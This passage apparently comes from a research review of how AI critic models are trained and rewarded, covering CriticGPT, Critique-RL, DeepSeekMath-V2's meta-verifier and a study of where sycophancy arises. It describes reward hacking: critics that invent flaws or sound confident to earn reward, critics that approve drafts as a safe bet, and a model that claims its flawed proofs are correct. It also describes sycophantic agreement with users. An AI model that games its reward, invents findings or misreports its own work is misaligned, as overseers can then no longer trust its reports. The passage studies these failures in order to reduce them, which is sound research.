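Raters may also credit objections they haven't checked. If an unchecked comment earns a full point, an invented flaw has an expected reward of 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. The critic then learns to sound as if it has found something serious. The same difficulty in checking can therefore produce nitpicks or false alarms, depending on how raters treat unverified claims.

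*Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) found that raters trust answers more when the tone is confident. The researchers told models to answer either authoritatively or cautiously, and hid this instruction from the raters. Compared with the researchers' own careful marking, the raters missed more factual errors in assertive answers. They also thought cautious answers contained more factual errors than ordinary ones, although the researchers had found fewer. Ratings of quality and assertiveness correlated at 0.68, but this may be because good answers seem more assertive.

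In a separate experiment with 900 texts, factual errors lowered the overall rating much less than a refusal to answer did. Raters also agreed less about factual errors (0.64, where 1 is perfect agreement) than about refusals (0.94), which are easier to spot. Fewer than 1% of the texts contained language errors, too few to estimate their effect, so the experiment doesn't show that raters care more about language than truth. The models date from 2023, and the texts were summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. If raters favour confident wording in critiques, they will rate "the conclusion is invalid" above "I may be misreading this, but the conclusion doesn't seem to follow", even when the second critic has the better evidence.

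### CriticGPT

In 2024, McAleese and colleagues made serious errors easier to check by having the raters plant them. They trained CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that reviews code, in three steps:

1. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and described each one as if they had found it in a review. They were also asked to confirm that an existing critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts.
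2. The same contractors compared four critiques of the altered code, three by models and one made from their own description. They rated whether each critique caught the inserted bug, missed any clear and severe problem, or contained a nitpick or an invented problem, and how good it was overall.
3. A second model, called a reward model, learned to predict the overall ratings. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to make CriticGPT write critiques that the reward model scored highly.

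In the calculation above, a rater who planted the bug can check for it almost every time. Raters agreed more about whether a critique included the known bug than about whether it was comprehensive or contained nitpicks. Critics trained only on code without planted bugs performed much worse in automatic tests. McAleese and colleagues suspect this was because raters disagreed more when they had no known bug to look for.

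CriticGPT caught many more inserted bugs than human reviewers did. The reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each program. For bugs that ChatGPT had made itself, raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to the human ones 63% of the time. But the human critiques contained far fewer nitpicks and invented problems than CriticGPT's. CriticGPT's critiques contained fewer than ChatGPT's, though McAleese and colleagues still considered the rate quite high.

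Reinforcement learning alone made CriticGPT more precise but led it to omit many types of error that were rare among the inserted bugs. Its critiques of ChatGPT's own mistakes could be less comprehensive than those from ChatGPT without the special training. Planting serious errors therefore corrects one bias in the reward but may teach the critic to ignore types of error that the contractors didn't think to plant.

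### Why longer critiques find more and invent more

To recover some of the missing findings, McAleese and colleagues added a search when CriticGPT writes a critique. The search forces the model to start a comment by quoting part of the code, samples four continuations, and keeps the two that the reward model scores highest. After four rounds, it has 28 candidate critiques and chooses the one with the highest value of

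$$r + \lambda h,$$

where *r* is the reward model's score, *h* is the number of passages the critique quotes, and λ sets how much extra comments are worth. A higher λ gives longer critiques, which catch more real problems but also contain more nitpicks and invented ones.

Longer critiques are more likely both to catch a bug and to contain a false claim, because each extra comment could do either. Suppose that each comment has an independent 10% chance of identifying a particular bug and a 20% chance of being false. A critique with four comments catches the bug 34% of the time and contains a false claim 59% of the time. With eight comments, these rise to 57% and 83%, although the critic is just as accurate, with a fifth of its comments false on average in both cases. Raters recorded whether a critique contained *at least one* nitpick or invented problem, so longer critiques would do worse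 on those questions even if the average comment were equally good.

The search can do better than simply adding comments because the reward model filters out some weak ones. Someone still has to choose λ, and McAleese and colleagues didn't know which balance would be best for training. Contractors who started from CriticGPT's comments and edited or deleted them improved the trade-off further. Their critiques were about as comprehensive as CriticGPT's but had fewer nitpicks and invented problems.

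The arithmetic of length also applies to prose, which is one reason to be careful about GPT-5's reviews with 36 concerns each. It is less clear whether the measured gains carry over to prose. McAleese and colleagues used mostly short programs, and they chose code partly because it is easier to establish whether a bug is real and important. Even experts often disagree about how serious a gap in an argument is.

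CriticGPT was also tested on general assistant tasks, most of which didn't involve code. Reviewers were shown its critiques of answers that a rater had called "flawless" but in which it reported a problem. In 24% of these cases, they agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. A second rater without a critique gave "flawless" answers a similarly poor rating only 6% of the time. The critic evidently found some problems outside code, but the comparison exaggerates its help, because the 24% covers only answers it had flagged, while the 6% covers "flawless" answers whether or not it had flagged them. Some reviewers may also have accepted persuasive but false objections.

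### Learning from reviews without a reward for finding errors

Developers can avoid ratings by training a critic to imitate human reviews. This training raises the probability of the words a referee wrote, whether or not those words identify an error. Most of them summarise the paper, praise it or make common requests, so a model can imitate them quite well without checking anything.

Suppose a 450-word review includes one 20-word sentence pointing out that a table contradicts the abstract. A model has to find the contradiction to predict that sentence, but it can predict much of the other 430 words from the paper's topic and the usual form of a review. The review also leaves out the hours the referee spent comparing numbers and following references, so the model is trained on the objections without the work behind them.

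The evidence fits this explanation but does not prove it. The small model trained on conference reviews found almost none of the errors that Zubeldia and colleagues planted, but a small error detector did little better, so the model's small size may be the main problem. Size is less likely to explain GPT-4o's results in *Mind the Blind Spots*, where training on expert reviews corrected the overall mix of topics but not the choice of topics for each paper.

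Training a critic to imitate another model's critiques has a similar weakness, because the critic also learns that model's mistakes. Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tried to reduce this in *Training Language Models to Critique with Multi-Agent Feedback* by collecting critiques from four models. GPT-4 then sorted the individual comments by quality and merged the good ones into a single critique for a 7-billion-parameter model to imitate.

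They then trained the critic on pairs of better and worse critiques. To check each pair, four small models revised the original answer eight times with each critique, and the researchers kept the pair only if the supposedly better critique led to better revisions. This second stage added 6.3 percentage points on CRITICEVAL but only 0.5 on another benchmark.

The data covered 123 kinds of task, a much wider range than the mathematics and code in most such work. But outside mathematics, a reward model determined whether a revision counted as better. If that model responds more to style than to accuracy, training could reward a critique that leads to smoother sentences over one that exposes a false claim.

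### Rewarding critiques that lead to a correct answer

When a problem has a known answer, researchers can reward a critic without asking anyone whether the critique looks good. One model answers, the critic comments, the first model revises, and the critic earns a reward if the revised answer is correct. *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) used this kind of reward for code and told its critic not to provide the solution. Without that rule, a critic could earn the reward by solving the problem itself and saying nothing about what was wrong with the original answer.

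Correcting a misspelling earns nothing under this scheme unless it changes the answer. However, *Critique-RL* (Xi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found that the reward alone produces poor critics. Critics that received a point for every correct revision objected too rarely, because approving a correct draft was a safe way to get the point. When critics instead received 1 point for turning a wrong answer into a right one and 0.2 for keeping a right answer right, they objected too often. A false objection to a correct draft could lose them only 0.2 points, while overlooking a wrong answer meant missing a full point.

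Their solution was to train the critic in two stages. In the first, it earns a point for correctly judging whether the draft is right:

$$r_{\text{judge}} = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if the critic's verdict is correct}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

In the second stage, it earns

$$r_{\text{revise}} + 0.2\,r_{\text{judge}},$$

where *r*<sub>revise</sub> is 1 if the revised answer is correct and 0 otherwise. A further penalty keeps the critic from drifting too far from the one that came out of the first stage. The table shows the percentage of correct final answers with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, as both writer and critic.

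| Critic | Competition maths | School maths | Multiple-choice algebra |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (first answer only) | 46 | 76 | 63 |
| Trained by imitation | 52 | 79 | 59 |
| Rewarded only for revisions | 54 | 81 | 65 |
| Trained in two stages | 58 | 88 | 66 |

The "rewarded only for revisions" row uses the method developed for code. With two-stage training, revised answers were on average 9 points more accurate than first answers. On competition maths, the critic's verdicts were 85% accurate with two-stage training and 71% accurate with the method developed for code. Some of the gain over the first answers may come from having a second attempt, but this can't explain the differences between critics.

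All these tests used mathematics, apart from a supplementary experiment on news summaries. Essays rarely have an answer key. Even where one exists, a correct final answer doesn't fully test the critique, because the writer may have ignored it and solved the problem alone. *RealCritic*'s similar scoring also gives credit in that case. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) therefore keeps a critique only if the revision is correct and a separate check finds the critique relevant and useful.

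*ProCrit* (2026) deals with generic comments more directly by giving no credit for feedback that produces no observable improvement. A critic that writes "add more detail" gets no credit if the comment doesn't change a wrong answer into a right one. But the task is detecting sarcasm in posts that combine images and text, which is very different from reviewing an argument.

### Checking that each flaw exists

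A critic can reach the right verdict for the wrong reason. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, encountered this problem when they trained a model to grade mathematical proofs. A complete proof scores 1, a proof with minor errors or omissions scores 0.5, and a fatally flawed proof scores 0. At first, the reward depended only on how close the critic's score *s′* was to the expert's score *s*:

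$$R_{\text{score}} = 1-|s'-s|.$$

A critic could therefore give a bad proof 0, justify the score with an invented flaw and still receive the full reward. To prevent this, Shao and colleagues trained a second model, called a meta-verifier, on experts' ratings of critiques to check whether the reported flaws exist and justify the score. They then multiplied the original reward by the meta-verifier's rating, so that a critique had to do well on both.

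Suppose that a proof has a fatal gap in step 4 and a minor omission in step 6, so its correct score is 0. With a perfect meta-verifier, the rewards would be:

| Flaw reported | Score given | Reward for score | Reward for flaws | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The fatal gap in step 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| An invented gap in step 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Only the minor omission in step 6 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

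This reward discourages superficial criticism as well as invented flaws. The critic can't earn the full reward by mentioning only the minor omission, because either its score will be wrong or the flaw won't justify the score. But the reward doesn't encourage completeness, since a critic that finds one fatal flaw earns nothing more for finding a second.

The average quality of the critiques, as rated by the meta-verifier, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the critic's scores stayed as accurate as before. But the critic had been trained to satisfy the meta-verifier, so some of the gain may come from learning what the meta-verifier accepts.

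Shao and colleagues also used these checks to train a model to criticise its own proofs. Before this training, the model tended to claim that its proofs were correct even when the separate critic could easily find flaws. The reward gave the proof's score a weight of 0.76 and the quality of the self-critique a weight of 0.24. A model that wrote a worthless proof therefore received 0.24 if it correctly explained the flaw and nothing if it called the proof perfect. After training, the model usually identified the real problems in proofs it couldn't complete.

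Shao and colleagues tested the method only on proofs. It may still suit prose better than rewarding correct revisions would, because checking a reported flaw doesn't require an answer key. If a critic claims that the abstract contradicts a table, a second model can compare the two. But training that second model would require experts to agree on which flaws are real and how much they matter, which may be difficult for essays.

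### Are preference data to blame for sycophancy?

Sharma and colleagues found that people's preferences favour answers that match the user's views, which suggests that training on preferences causes sycophancy. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested this on three small models whose developers had released a copy from each stage of training. A base model first learns to predict text. Supervised fine-tuning then trains it to imitate example answers, and preference training teaches it to favour the better of two answers.

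The researchers used three benchmarks, on which a higher percentage means more sycophancy. The first measures how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects, the second how often it agrees with the user's opinions, and the third how much it flatters or indulges people who ask for personal advice.

| Benchmark | Model | Base | After imitation | After preference training | Final |
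|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objections | SmolLM3 3B | 66 | 53 | 48 | 43 |
| Objections | OLMo 3 7B | 78 | 61 | 64 | 68 |
| Objections | Tülu 3 8B | 59 | 51 | 45 | 46 |
| Opinions | SmolLM3 3B | 71 | 92 | 92 | 92 |
| Opinions | OLMo 3 7B | 72 | 80 | 82 | 94 |
| Opinions | Tülu 3 8B | 72 | 85 | 92 | 94 |
| Personal advice | SmolLM3 3B | 41 | 77 | 74 | 75 |
| Personal advice | OLMo 3 7B | 53 | 84 | 88 | 87 |
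| Personal advice | Tülu 3 8B | 48 | 75 | 74 | 74 |

Preference training raised sycophancy in four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points, and lowered it in another four. Most of the sycophancy was already there after the imitation stage. The largest late increase came from a final round of reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, which raised OLMo 3's agreement with opinions by nearly 12 points.

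Yang and colleagues also identified a pattern of internal activity that accompanied agreement with the user, then measured how strongly each set of training data produced it. In all three models, the preferred answers produced it more strongly on average than the rejected ones. But the imitation stage used 7 to 43 times as many examples as the preference stage and included the datasets that produced the pattern most strongly. Preference data can therefore favour sycophancy without being its main source.

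This is good evidence against preference training as the sole cause in these three models, but it doesn't rule out human preferences as a cause. Many of the example answers were written by other models that had undergone preference training, so sycophancy may have entered through those answers. The preference stages here also trained directly on pairs of answers, whereas CriticGPT was trained to produce outputs that a reward model scored highly, and that method could have a stronger effect.

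None of the three benchmarks involves criticising a text. A model could become less likely to abandon correct answers and still learn to report typos because raters can check them easily. Researchers could test this separately by giving each released copy the same texts, with planted typos and reasoning errors, and seeing which detection rate changes after each stage. Models this small might find too few reasoning errors to reveal a fall in detection, so the test would need some errors that the base model can already recognise.
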